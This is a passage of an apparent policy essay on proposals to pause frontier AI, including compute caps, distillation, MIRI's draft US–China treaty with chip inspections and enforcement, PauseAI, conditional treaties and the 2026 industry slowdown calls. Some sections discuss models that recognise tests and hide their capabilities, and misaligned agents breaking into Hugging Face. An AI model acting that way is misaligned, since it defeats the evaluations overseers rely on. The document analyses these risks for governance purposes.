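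Even so, size is a fair guide when models are of similar age. Epoch AI sometimes estimates a language model's training compute from its benchmark scores. For models whose compute was already known, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. That is accurate enough to distinguish a run of 10²⁴ operations from one of 10²⁶, but not from one of 2 × 10²⁴.

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) only as a first filter for identifying which models regulators should examine. They argued that compute alone should not determine what a developer must do. Their defence fits the extra duties in the EU's AI Act but does not justify a ban.

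However, a regulator who uses compute to sort risky models from harmless ones has to be right about both, while people who propose a cap only have to be right that general models below it are harmless. They accept that it will also stop many harmless models above it. Hooker's objection is therefore mostly about the harmless models a cap would stop. It bears on safety only if small general models can be dangerous, which could happen mainly through improvement after training or copying from larger models.

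Developers can make a finished model much more capable. Ho cites 2023 estimates that a single improvement, such as better prompting or access to software tools, was often worth as much as 5 to 30 times more training compute. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, brought a roughly tenfold gain on science and mathematics tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also describes longer reasoning during use as a separate source of progress.

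Large old models are the greater worry here. If developers improved a model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP by as much as a 30-fold scale-up would, they would move almost one and a half tenfold steps up the range in the first calculation and have a 37% chance of crossing the threshold. This could happen without any new training run above 10²⁴ FLOP.

MIRI's separate limit on post-training is meant to prevent this, and it would stop the kind of long practice that produced the best reasoning models. It doesn't cover methods that don't change a model's parameters, such as writing better prompts, connecting the model to new tools or letting it think for longer. Aguirre's limit on running speed covers some of this, but very loosely, since a system could still use up to about 100,000 H100s at once. Barnett accepts that if long reasoning made models dangerous, governments might have to monitor how people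 use them. He hopes such reasoning would need so much compute that only large, already monitored clusters could run it.

Copying works through distillation, in which developers train a small model on a larger one's answers. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's performance using 3% of its training compute. A capped developer today could also learn from others' research. Epoch AI points out that a company's final training run comes after a long series of experiments, and a competitor who knows which ideas worked can avoid most of the expense of those experiments.

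This helps explain why Scher's estimates are so high. He measured how quickly developers catch up with a capability somebody has already reached, and copying makes that easier. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, objected that the results varied wildly with small choices of method. In one group of models, the compute needed fell almost 30,000-fold in a year. Shah also thought that later models were more likely to have been trained for the benchmarks.

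Shah and Scher nevertheless made similar forecasts. In September 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and Shah predicted that a year later somebody would match its benchmark score with about 3 × 10²³. Scher thought a fall of that size was quite likely. If they were right, developers could by now train a model as good as DeepSeek's with well under the compute that MIRI's cap allows.

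Ho notes that distillation can't take a small model past its teacher. A capped developer might therefore catch up with today's best models within two or three years, then slow down once there was no better model left to copy. This is somewhat reassuring, because the models available to copy have not led to a takeover. The reassurance no longer holds if someone secretly trains a larger model, or if the improvements to old models described above produce a better teacher.

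To deal with copying, Aguirre would add the teacher model's compute to the smaller model's total. A model distilled from one of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would use up half of his limit before its own training began. MIRI's inspectors would instead check the training code and data of every run above 10²² FLOP and allow only approved methods. A developer who stayed below that level could distil freely, and if methods improved a hundredfold, a 10²² FLOP run would do what a 10²⁴ FLOP run does now.

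## How MIRI's proposed treaty would work

A cap on training does little good if one country ignores it, so MIRI's treaty team wrote its limits into a draft agreement between states. The fifteen articles cover who would run the halt, how inspectors would check it and what members could do about countries that refused to join. Scher and colleagues, who published the draft in November 2025, call their numbers best guesses for negotiators to revise. They expect governments to split the contents among several treaties, as happened with nuclear weapons.

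### Why the halt has to be global

The treaty team modelled much of its text on the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1970, under which most countries renounced nuclear weapons but kept access to nuclear power. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three built bombs. North Korea joined but later left and tested a bomb. People still tend to count the NPT as a success because it kept the number of nuclear powers small.

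On the Race premise, a halt with four exceptions would fail. Rivals can deter a nuclear power from using its weapons, but a misaligned superintelligence would threaten everyone, including its makers, whether or not anyone chose to use it. Scher and colleagues consider one built outside the agreement as dangerous as a mass nuclear exchange. Article I would therefore require members to assist, or at least not obstruct, reasonable efforts to stop non-members.

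The race to build advanced AI also explains why one country's restraint would achieve little. The 2026 conference version of Scher and colleagues' paper kept their estimate that a lone American pause would gain about six months. Measurements from late 2026 showed downloadable models trailing closed ones by about that much or less. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best downloadable model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. In October, Epoch AI put downloadable models six to seven months behind in cybersecurity.

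Both comparisons leave out the models that companies are still testing in private, so the real gap may be wider. Chinese companies might also catch up within months of an American pause and then slow down, because copying is easier than leading. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how long it would take to get from that point to superintelligence. Their six months is how long the United States would keep its lead if it paused alone, and a dangerous system could take longer to arrive.

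### A coalition run by two countries

Under Article III, the United States and China would form an Executive Council that decides by consensus. They would appoint the head of a Coalition Technical Body, which would track chips, check their use and control research. Other countries could join the coalition, and some could attend the council's debates, but they would have no vote unless the two founders admitted them to the council. Under Article XIV, the founders could amend the agreement for all members.

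An undated draft on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a more conventional structure. It would create an International Superintelligence Agency with a fifteen-member council, which would decide most matters by majority. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would each have a seat, and the other ten would go to elected countries. Scher and colleagues preferred a small council because it could act faster and would reflect who leads in AI. In its 2026 summary, MIRI acknowledges that the council may never grow beyond the two founders. A council of two makes the agreement easier to start but gives other governments less reason to trust it.

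Each founder could also veto individual training runs. Under Article IV, any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the data centre. In the website draft, a developer could go ahead if the agency had not replied or asked for more time within 30 days. The numerical limits have a precedent in arms control. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, which left less room for dispute than a ban on "large" tests would have.

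Taiwan poses a difficulty because it makes most of the world's AI chips and China claims it as its own territory. The treaty team's model is Taiwan's existing arrangement for nuclear inspections. Taiwan is not a member of the NPT, but it accepts visits from the UN's nuclear inspectors, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), under an arrangement with the agency and the United States.

### Finding the chips that already exist

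Article V would give governments 120 days to find every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s and bring it into a monitored facility. Large data centres could stay where they are. Owners of small clusters would have to move them to bigger sites, but would still own the chips and could use them remotely, as cloud customers do now. Each government would give the Technical Body a register of its chips, update it every 90 days and announce any transfer two weeks ahead. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors had certified their destruction. This system follows the pattern of START I, the 1991 treaty that cut American and Soviet nuclear arsenals, in which the two sides told each other where their weapons were and then carried out hundreds of inspections.

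The biggest data centres are hard to hide. An H100 chip draws about 700 watts, roughly as much as an average American home, so a site with hundreds of thousands of them uses as much electricity as a small city. Satellites can see the power lines. Inspectors might also visit aluminium smelters, which need similar lines, to make sure nobody had secretly converted one into a data centre. For smaller clusters, governments would rely on sales records, interviews with technicians, payments to owners who come forward and police stings.

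Scher and colleagues calculated how quickly clusters of different sizes could complete a banned run.

| Size of cluster (H100s) | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | How easy it is to find | Target for registering it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Easy | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | Just over a day | Probably easy | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear | Day 10 |
| 100 | Almost 4 months | Probably hard | Day 100 |
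| 16 | 2 years | Hard | Year 2 |

The targets come from an appendix, and the last one misses the 120-day deadline in the treaty's text. The row for 1,000 chips is more worrying, because a government might hide a cluster of that size and finish a banned run in under two weeks. Scher and colleagues believe that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, and one per cent of the lower figure would be enough for a cluster of that size.

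However, a single run at the limit should be harmless with 2025 methods. At the same speed, 1,000 chips would need about 16 years to match the largest known training run. Ten thousand chips would need about 19 months, but intelligence services could probably find a site that big. Small hidden clusters would be a serious danger mainly if training methods improved a lot.

### Tracking new chips and checking what they do

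New chips are easier to track. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk at the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, Scher (2025) guessed that about three factories make the main processors for nearly all AI chips. Under Article VI, monitors would follow each chip from the factory until it is installed in a declared data centre. Any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The council could also limit yearly production, so that no country could build up a stockpile and then leave the treaty.

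Inspectors did something similar under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, when they waited outside former missile factories, weighed the larger vehicles that came out and X-rayed some of them. A chip's purpose is harder to judge from the outside than a missile's. China is also building its own chip supply chain, so its cooperation would be essential.

Under Article VII, the owners of monitored chips could keep running existing AI models but could not use the chips for large training runs. During training, groups of chips process different data and must keep exchanging the resulting corrections to the model. Separate groups barely need to communicate when they are only answering users' questions. Inspectors could therefore limit the connections between groups, which would make a large training run impractically slow but still let a chatbot work. They could also monitor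 power use, install cameras and repeat a sample of the declared work on other chips to check that the results match. If these measures did not give enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

Much of this is still untested. Scher said in his talk that there were three big papers on verifying the use of chips, including his own, and that researchers were "not totally sure what to do". The agreement cites his paper with Lisa Thiergart and two 2025 studies, one by Mauricio Baker and colleagues and the other by Ben Harack and colleagues. Baker's group concluded that states could eventually check compliance in six largely independent ways, from security features inside chips to whistleblower programmes, but that many of the necessary tools did not yet exist or had not been tested against serious attempts to defeat them.

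Scher and colleagues would keep inspectors on site to check compliance until chips can report reliably on their own use, even when a government is trying to cheat. They cite an estimate that such chips are two to five years away. American regulators already keep two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant, and the IAEA has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras at nuclear sites.

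Delay could make the treaty harder to verify. Inspectors can tell whether chips are training a new model more easily than they can tell what an existing model is working on. In August 2025, Scher and his co-authors saw little need to check what existing models were doing, because no model could do much to advance AI research. That is less clear now that OpenAI's agents complete many of the company's shorter research tasks. If such agents came to do most AI research, inspectors would have to read or classify what the models were doing, which Scher described as a much harder problem.

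### What researchers could and could not do

The proposed treaty would restrict AI research as well as chips. If research were unrestricted, training methods would improve, and inspectors would have to monitor ever smaller clusters and eventually home computers. The treaty team doubts that anyone could do that and thinks it would be wrong to try. Restricting a few thousand specialists is meant to spare everyone else from such monitoring.

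Four kinds of research would come under Article VIII:

- training methods that would make general AI much more capable, or much cheaper to develop
- ways to train a model across scattered sites or to get round the compute limits
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- more powerful or efficient designs for those chips

The Technical Body would divide this research into work that scientists could do under monitoring and work that members would have to ban. Members would also have to prevent people from funding, teaching or publishing the banned work.

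Under the treaty, a scientist could still build a program that finds tumours, designs drugs or drives a car, and could train any model below 10²² FLOP without permission. Someone who invented a successor to the transformer could not publish it. Some research would be harder to classify. Training a model on people's ratings, for example, grew partly out of safety research and then became a standard way to make commercial chatbots more useful. The Technical Body would have to decide whether a similar idea today was a safety method or a forbidden advance.

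The stricter draft on the book's website would restrict any improvement to the methods behind frontier models and all research into AI other than machine learning. By November 2025, Scher and colleagues had narrowed the restrictions to work that would materially advance progress towards superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify.

MIRI's main precedent for restricting AI research is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, a principle known as "born secret". This principle may be unconstitutional. In 1979 the US government sued to stop a magazine, The Progressive, from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never ruled. A ban on publishing AI research would probably raise the same constitutional question, and a treaty cannot override the First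 Amendment.

Article IX allows for checks on the ban through interviews with researchers, a record of where they work and auditors inside high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. About 70,000 people attend the leading conferences. Governments could also give people a reason to comply, as they did from 1994 through a centre that found peaceful work for Soviet weapons scientists. Scher still called checking the ban one of the plan's big question marks. A few people with ordinary computers could work on a new approach to AI without satellites detecting them.

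### Countries that refuse or cheat

Article VI gives governments a practical reason to join, because members could buy and run AI chips under supervision, while sellers would normally have to refuse non-members. Non-members could still rent chips in a member's data centre, unless members decided to stop that too. The coalition would respond to dangerous AI work with export controls, then sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council.

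If those failed, any member could take "Protective Actions" under Article XII against a country or group trying to build superintelligence. These could include sabotaging computers, seizing chips or bombing a data centre. The member would need credible evidence, would have to explain publicly what it was attacking and why, and would have to stop once the danger was over. Members would promise not to retaliate against an attack that met these conditions. The precedents are American and Israeli operations against Iran's nuclear programme: the Stuxnet computer worm, which wrecked centrifuges around 2010, and the air strikes of June 2025.

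A country that left the treaty would still be subject to these rules. North Korea left the NPT and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. Under Article XV, a country would have to give a year's notice and, during that year, hand over or disable its large clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. If it later tried to build superintelligence, members could attack it, as they could any other non-member.

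### Would secret projects survive the inspections?

Scher worries most about the treaty's two founders, the United States and China. He imagines each setting some chips aside before the inspectors arrive and recruiting top scientists for a hidden laboratory. The treaty team replies that a project with many chips also needs electricity, engineers and suppliers, and that some of the people involved would themselves fear superintelligence. Article X would protect whistleblowers and offer them and their families asylum. The two countries would also keep spying on each other, and the Technical Body would share everything it learned with both.

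Either founder could also request a challenge inspection, a visit to a suspicious site at 24 hours' notice. Under the November text, the council would have to approve it by consensus, so China could block an inspection in China and the United States could block one in America. The founders are the only countries with this veto, and they are also the ones best able to cheat. The treaty team borrowed the idea of challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention, where it takes three-quarters of the council to stop one. In the draft on the book's website, a simple majority could approve one. A refusal would make the other side suspicious, but it would reveal much less than an inspection.

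A government might also openly expel the inspectors. With 100,000 H100s already running in one declared data centre, it could match the largest known training run in about two months. Scher and colleagues accept this danger, known as breakout, because the alternative is to destroy the world's AI chips and the factories that make them, which would lengthen a breakout to perhaps ten years but also deprive people of today's AI. They count on other countries seeing the violation and disabling the site in time, which is easier when the chips are all in one known place. They also suggest that the two powers could install switches in each other's clusters, so that either could permanently shut down the other's chips.

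### Would inspectors become spies?

The treaty team lists leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of its plan. Foreign officials would enter data centres that may hold medical records, trade secrets or military files. Under Article IV, developers would have to show them the code and data for every medium-sized training run.

The agreement has several protections for secrets. Inspectors could not take storage devices away, and a log would record what they looked at. In a challenge inspection, the inspected country and the country that requested the inspection would both have to accept each member of the team. Intelligence agencies and armed forces could have automatic monitoring instead of foreign inspectors. The halt also helps a little, because companies allowed to train only small models with approved methods have fewer valuable training secrets.

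The November draft is still less private than the version on the book's website. In the website version, the agency would keep the details of a declared training run to itself unless it found a violation. Scher and colleagues would have the Technical Body share them with both founding countries, because they judged that neither would rely on anyone else's word. A treaty between rivals therefore requires giving up some privacy. Lighter monitoring of military sites also has a drawback, since those are the best places to hide a secret project.

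### Could enforcement start a war?

Scher and colleagues say that force must be the last resort. Most treaties leave threats of force unstated, but theirs states the threat openly because they think a clear threat is less likely to need carrying out. In its 2026 summary, MIRI argues that the agreement would make war less likely, because states that understood the danger might attack a rival's data centres even without a treaty, and the treaty would give them inspections and talks to try first.

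This argument is strongest for members, which would have agreed to the rules, but the most likely targets would not have signed the treaty. A nuclear-armed country outside the coalition would have no duty to accept that an attack on its territory was justified, and the treaty contains no special provision for that case. Members would also have little protection from one another. The council would review each attack afterwards, but it acts by consensus, so the United States could block a finding against an American strike.

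Deterrence may also work less well than the treaty team hopes. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) argues that some powerful people would want the wealth and power they expect from superintelligence so much that threats would not stop them, and that other countries would have to make the project physically impossible. If so, members might have to use force fairly often, and it is uncertain how much that would achieve. Two months after the 2025 strikes on Iran, Scher said that it was not yet clear how effective they had been. An air strike on a data centre would destroy chips, but not a model already copied elsewhere.

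### Would it help authoritarian governments?

An agreement under which governments gather the world's AI chips, track researchers and punish banned research could help a dictator. Scher and colleagues accept this but think the present course is worse. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, they write, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in the world, with little public oversight. They add that democracies already inspect nuclear plants and keep some research secret, and that narrow legal powers, shared control and openness could limit abuse.

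How convincing this is depends on Reach. If developers are close to superintelligence, observing a few thousand people is a minor intrusion if it avoids a permanent monopoly of power. If they are decades away, the surveillance would still begin at once, though the monopoly would be a distant risk. The version on the book's website let inspectors monitor the whereabouts of people who had worked in restricted fields, while the November text mentions only their employment, a slight change in researchers' favour. But the treaty team also suggests in a note that deliberately trying to build superintelligence might one day count as a crime against humanity. When they released the agreement, Scher and colleagues listed authoritarianism among the concerns they still planned to examine.

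### Getting from here to a treaty

Scher and colleagues concede that no government has the political will to sign their agreement. One reason Scher gave in his talk is money. The market for ozone-damaging chemicals was worth about $10 billion when countries banned them, while NVIDIA alone was worth $4 trillion in 2025. A market's size and a company's share value aren't directly comparable, but far more money would clearly be at stake.

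MIRI points to past enemies who joined forces. Athens and Sparta fought Persia together, Britain and the United States allied with the Soviet Union against Hitler, and China's Nationalists and Communists suspended a civil war to resist Japan. MIRI argues that old rivalries would matter less if leaders came to see superintelligence as a threat on that scale. In each of those cases, though, an army was already attacking or about to attack. The danger from superintelligence is still a forecast, and AI companies are offering governments economic growth and military strength. MIRI admits that people could reasonably object that the threat is neither clear nor external, but expects it to become clearer with time.

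According to MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, members of both the US House and Senate have asked for concrete proposals. These requests do not imply support for MIRI's treaty, and MIRI distinguishes between bills that Congress might pass now and measures that would deal with the main problem.

The treaty team therefore sketched a gradual route, which it presents as one possibility and not a recommendation:

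1. The American and Chinese leaders would promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals or banks, and would start counting their own chips.
2. Officials would set up secure lines of communication, tell each other each year about their most powerful systems and give notice of major training runs.
3. The two countries would negotiate limits and test ways of checking them.
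4. They would bring the full agreement into force and persuade others to join.
5. Researchers would use the time to work out how to build superintelligence safely, while governments prepared for its effects on jobs and power.
6. Developers would build it under international supervision.

The early steps would be useful even if the later ones were never taken. Hotlines and advance notice of training runs could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, and a count of chips would help with ordinary export controls. The early steps also fit Barnett and Scher's earlier research agenda, which favoured building an "Off Switch", the legal and technical means to stop AI development, before anyone decides to use it.

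Scher himself pointed out that going slowly is risky, because a government that expected inspectors in a year would have that year to build a secret data centre and move chips into it. Meanwhile, companies would make more chips, and AI systems would take over more of the research that inspectors need to watch. The treaty team would reduce the risk by having intelligence agencies start looking for large clusters before any agreement takes effect, so that each country has its own estimate to compare with what the other declared.

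## When a pause would start and what would end it

MIRI's agreement would begin when the United States and China brought it into force and last until both agreed to change it. Other proposals tie the start, the end or both to an event, such as a failed safety test or a finished set of rules.

Pausing too early or resuming too late could delay useful technology by years, while pausing too late or resuming too early could allow a dangerous system to be built. People who expect a sudden takeover think nobody could correct the second mistake, so they will accept a high risk of the first. They want to stop now, because a warning may come too late, and to resume only on very strong evidence that it is safe. People who expect trouble to build up slowly have less reason to insist on either.

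### PauseAI wants to stop now

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in May 2023, two months after the Future of Life Institute's letter. In the October 2024 version of its proposal, the group calls for a pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4 until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control.

PauseAI (2024) counts a model as more powerful than GPT-4 if it has over a trillion parameters, took over 10²⁵ FLOP to train or is likely to exceed GPT-4's abilities. The FLOP limit is about half of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 itself, so it also covers some models trained with less compute than GPT-4. Narrow programs, such as those that look for cancer in scans, are exempt.

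The group's later summaries refer to the most powerful general AI systems instead of GPT-4. The two wordings meant much the same thing in 2023, but today the older one would forbid training runs that companies carry out routinely, while the newer one sets a limit that moves with the frontier. Someone worried about a hidden threshold should prefer the older wording, since it leaves more room for error.

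PauseAI wants all UN member states to sign a treaty setting up an agency like the IAEA. The agency would have to approve new training runs above a certain size. The group suggests a billion parameters, fewer than OpenAI's GPT-2 had in 2019. The agency would also have to approve each model's release, after independent testers had found no dangerous capabilities. PauseAI warns that such tests are not enough on their own, which is a reason to stop before a model fails one.

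The treaty could take a long time. It took 22 years for every UN member to join the Montreal Protocol, which phased out ozone-damaging chemicals. PauseAI therefore wants individual countries to act immediately, above all the United States, or even California alone, because nearly all the leading companies are there. But it doesn't expect any country to pause for long while others continue.

The condition for ending the pause is even more demanding. PauseAI says in one place that people must know how to build such systems safely, and in another that their safety must be guaranteed. It accepts that nobody may ever solve the alignment problem, in which case the pause would be permanent. The group also thinks superintelligence is too powerful for any one company or country to control, so safety alone would not be enough to end the pause.

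### Waiting for a warning

In 2024 the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, under which countries would agree in advance to pause if the risk became unacceptable. Developers could keep training models above a compute threshold, but under strict oversight. Auditors would examine the models, the company's information security and how the company was run. A network of AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models, could then order a pause. The nonprofit says the treaty would need the United States and China, and should ideally cover military systems too.

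Governments might find this easier to sign, because they would give up little until the evidence is bad. *Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI, applies a similar idea to companies. When a model failed tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer would pause some of its work, and its rivals would do the same once they learned of the failure. They would all resume after putting safety measures in place and meeting set thresholds.

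Both schemes depend on the danger showing up early enough, which we can write as:

warning time needed = time between tests + time to decide + time to make the pause work

If the institutes test every three months and take a month to decide, and governments then need the 120 days that MIRI allows for finding large clusters, the danger would have to be visible about eight months before it became overwhelming. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) discusses OpenAI's measurements of how well 13 of its models, before post-training, predict a fixed sample of the company's own code. The models' error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. At the new rate, it falls as much in eight months as it would have in almost five years at the old rate. Better prediction isn't the same as greater danger, but the institutes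 would have to judge much larger changes in the same time.

Testing is also getting harder, as Kinniment and colleagues found at METR, and a model that recognised a test could hide what it can do. Auditing the company as well as the model helps. In June 2026, OpenAI's staff investigated an alert about the package service and let the test continue. An outside auditor could have objected to that decision without knowing exactly what the agents could do.

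A warning also has to lead to a pause. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking in the company's own safety framework. OpenAI responded by strengthening its monitoring, alignment work and security. People outside the company were using GPT-6 Astra by October. Under the Conditional Treaty, someone other than the developer would have decided whether to pause.

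When a pause would start depends as much on the level of risk the institutes count as unacceptable as on how they measure it. The Existential Risk Observatory cites the American benchmark for reactor core damage, once per 10,000 years, as an example of a numerical limit. The 5% median from the 2023 survey of AI researchers, spread over a century, is five in 10,000 a year. That is five times the nuclear limit, for a far worse accident. The researchers were estimating the risk from all future AI, not from one model, but institutes that applied the nuclear limit might still have to order a pause on the day the treaty took effect. With a looser limit, such as 5% a year, they might never order one.

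The Observatory designed the treaty to prevent loss of control, but it does not assume that the first very capable AI would immediately defeat everyone. It thinks well-behaved AI could realistically help defend against a dangerous one, though it says researchers have done little to find out whether defence would win. That view leaves room to wait for a warning, whereas anyone who thinks the first dangerous system would win outright has to hope that the tests catch it beforehand.

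### What would count as proof of safety

The proposals differ even more in how they end.

| Proposal | When the halt starts | What ends it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, 2023 | At once | Shared safety protocols, after at least six months | Unclear |
| PauseAI | At once, in one country if necessary | Guaranteed safety and democratic control | An international agency |
| MIRI | When the agreement takes effect | Researchers learn how to build superintelligence safely | The United States and China |
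| Conditional Treaty | When the risk becomes unacceptable | The risk becomes acceptable again | AI safety institutes |
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | At once | Scientific consensus and public support | Unclear |
| American bill: pause on advanced AI | When the bill becomes law | A new regulator has rules in place | The regulator |
| American bill: ban on superintelligence | When the bill becomes law | Nothing in the bill | Congress, by changing the law |

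The British bill has no step at which scientists or a regulator would declare superintelligence safe, so Parliament would have to change the law.

Someone who thinks a mistake would be final would naturally want proof of safety before ending a pause. Repeated tests may not provide it, because some dangerous models might recognise a test and behave well. Suppose a new model has an even chance of being dangerous, safe models always pass a test, and dangerous ones pass one time in ten. After four passes in a row, the chance that the model is dangerous would be about one in 10,000. But if one in five dangerous models can recognise a test and behave well every time, the chance never falls below one in six, however many tests the model passes.

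The better AI is at deception, the less developers can prove by testing it. They would need other evidence, such as a way of reading a model's aims from its internal workings or a theory of why a certain kind of training produces honest systems. Nobody has either in a form that would satisfy a sceptic. Matthew Barnett therefore fairly warns that a pause lasting until safety is proven would become indefinite, although PauseAI accepts that outcome and MIRI would rather wait than proceed on a guess.

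A working regulator is a much easier condition to meet, but publishing rules doesn't show that they are adequate. Officials might copy the companies' existing practices, or an administration that disliked the pause might publish weak rules within weeks. An administration that liked the pause could delay the rules for years. The American bill would protect against weak rules by keeping its separate ban on superintelligence in place, provided that officials could tell when advanced AI was getting close to superintelligence.

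MIRI leaves the decision to end the halt to the two governments with the strongest reasons to distrust each other. Their council decides by consensus, so either could keep the halt in place. This protects against resuming too early unless both governments want the technology at the same time. Other countries would bear the risk without a vote.

### Scientific consensus and public support

The *Statement on Superintelligence* would keep the ban until there is "broad scientific consensus" and "strong public buy-in". Scientists would have to agree that developers will build superintelligence safely, not just that they could. They might agree that a safe method exists and still doubt that competing companies would use it.

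The statement does not say which scientists count or how many must agree. If consensus required nine in ten researchers to agree, the 38% in the 2023 survey who saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome could keep the ban in place by themselves. Many of the people who know the most also work for companies that would profit from lifting the ban. Governments could set up a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses published research and has governments approve its summaries line by line. But the new body's researchers would be judging a machine nobody had built, without the equivalent of climate science's long temperature records.

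Public opinion is easier to measure, and it currently favours restrictions. PauseAI puts American support for a pause at 64% to 69%. The 69% figure matches the first of these polls.

| Poll | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 3 April 2023 | 20,810 US adults | Whether to support a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development | 69% in favour |
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 2,444 US adults | Whether to support a pause on some kinds of AI research | 51% in favour, 25% against |
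| YouGov for ControlAI, January 2025 | 2,344 British adults | Whether to outlaw AI that is smarter than humans | 60% in favour |
| Future of Life Institute, September–October 2025 | 2,000 US adults | When, if ever, companies should develop superhuman AI | 64% said not until it is proven safe, or never |

The first two polls covered nearly the same subject in the same month, but their results are 18 points apart. In the Rethink Priorities poll, a fifth of people chose a neutral answer, so some of the supporters in the YouGov poll probably held no strong view. Campaigners for a ban paid for the last two polls. None of the four questions mentioned possible downsides of a pause, such as slower medical progress.

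The 64% also combines two groups who disagree about whether a ban should ever end. Proof of safety could later persuade the people who asked for it, but not the people who said "never". A poll that separated them would make it easier to judge whether public support is ever likely to be strong enough to lift a ban. The statement also doesn't specify which countries' publics have to agree. Americans might vote to go ahead with a system that could kill people in countries that had no vote.

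### The slowdown calls of September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. A researcher had recently resigned from the company, warning of the danger to humanity. Amodei took his title from the July statement by AI company employees, which he had signed along with the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies responded by endorsing a slower pace within nine hours. Sam Altman had told Fortune that companies needed to put competition aside, and had hinted at a joint plan (Oreskovic, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*).

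Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was the Hugging Face break-in. He thought that a group of agents just as misaligned but more capable could have done catastrophic damage, and feared that within six to 12 months such a group could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers. He put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars, a disaster that people could survive.

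By "pacing" he meant that companies should keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, with outsiders checking that they had. He thought the pause proposed in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models were worth studying, in his view, and he argued that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk.

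His plan had three steps:

1. Each company would give outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with help from governments, since some agreements between competitors could break competition law.
3. Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they could check compliance.

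ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes several levels of international agreement that Amodei had in mind. The easiest would ban obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would require tests before release, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still. He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but left each side able to deter the other. The comparison works for countries that worry about losing their lead but less well for a sudden takeover, because approaching an uncontrollable system more slowly is safer only if people learn to control it on the way.

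The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström made this objection by comparing AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He wrote that Amodei wanted to slow from 90 kilometres an hour to 50, when the driver needed to stop. If the driver can't see the edge, slowing down only delays the fall. Amodei would have to reply that the fog is thinning, because researchers can now learn from existing models.

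### How governments answered

Castillo and Chan (2026), in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*, report that the day after the essay appeared, President Trump played down calls to slow AI, said the United States was ahead of China and added that "whoever wins AI, wins". Beijing objected to a different part of the essay, in which Amodei wanted China's cooperation but also wanted to keep restricting its supply of advanced chips. A foreign ministry spokesman replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI.

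Both governments then took smaller steps. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in late September, the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. On 29 September, six AI firms signed a voluntary accord with Trump at the White House. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it covered internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. These measures check a company's work but don't limit its speed. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House was considering making the commitments binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

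Two weeks earlier, Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics, had objected to AI companies policing themselves. Amodei had compared outside evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf answered that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. He also noted that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public.

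### What the companies have done since

In November OpenAI let four outside groups (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) begin assessing its safety work. Altman had called Amodei's idea of employee-like access "great" and promised to match it. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of groups but judged that their access fell short of what Altman had promised.

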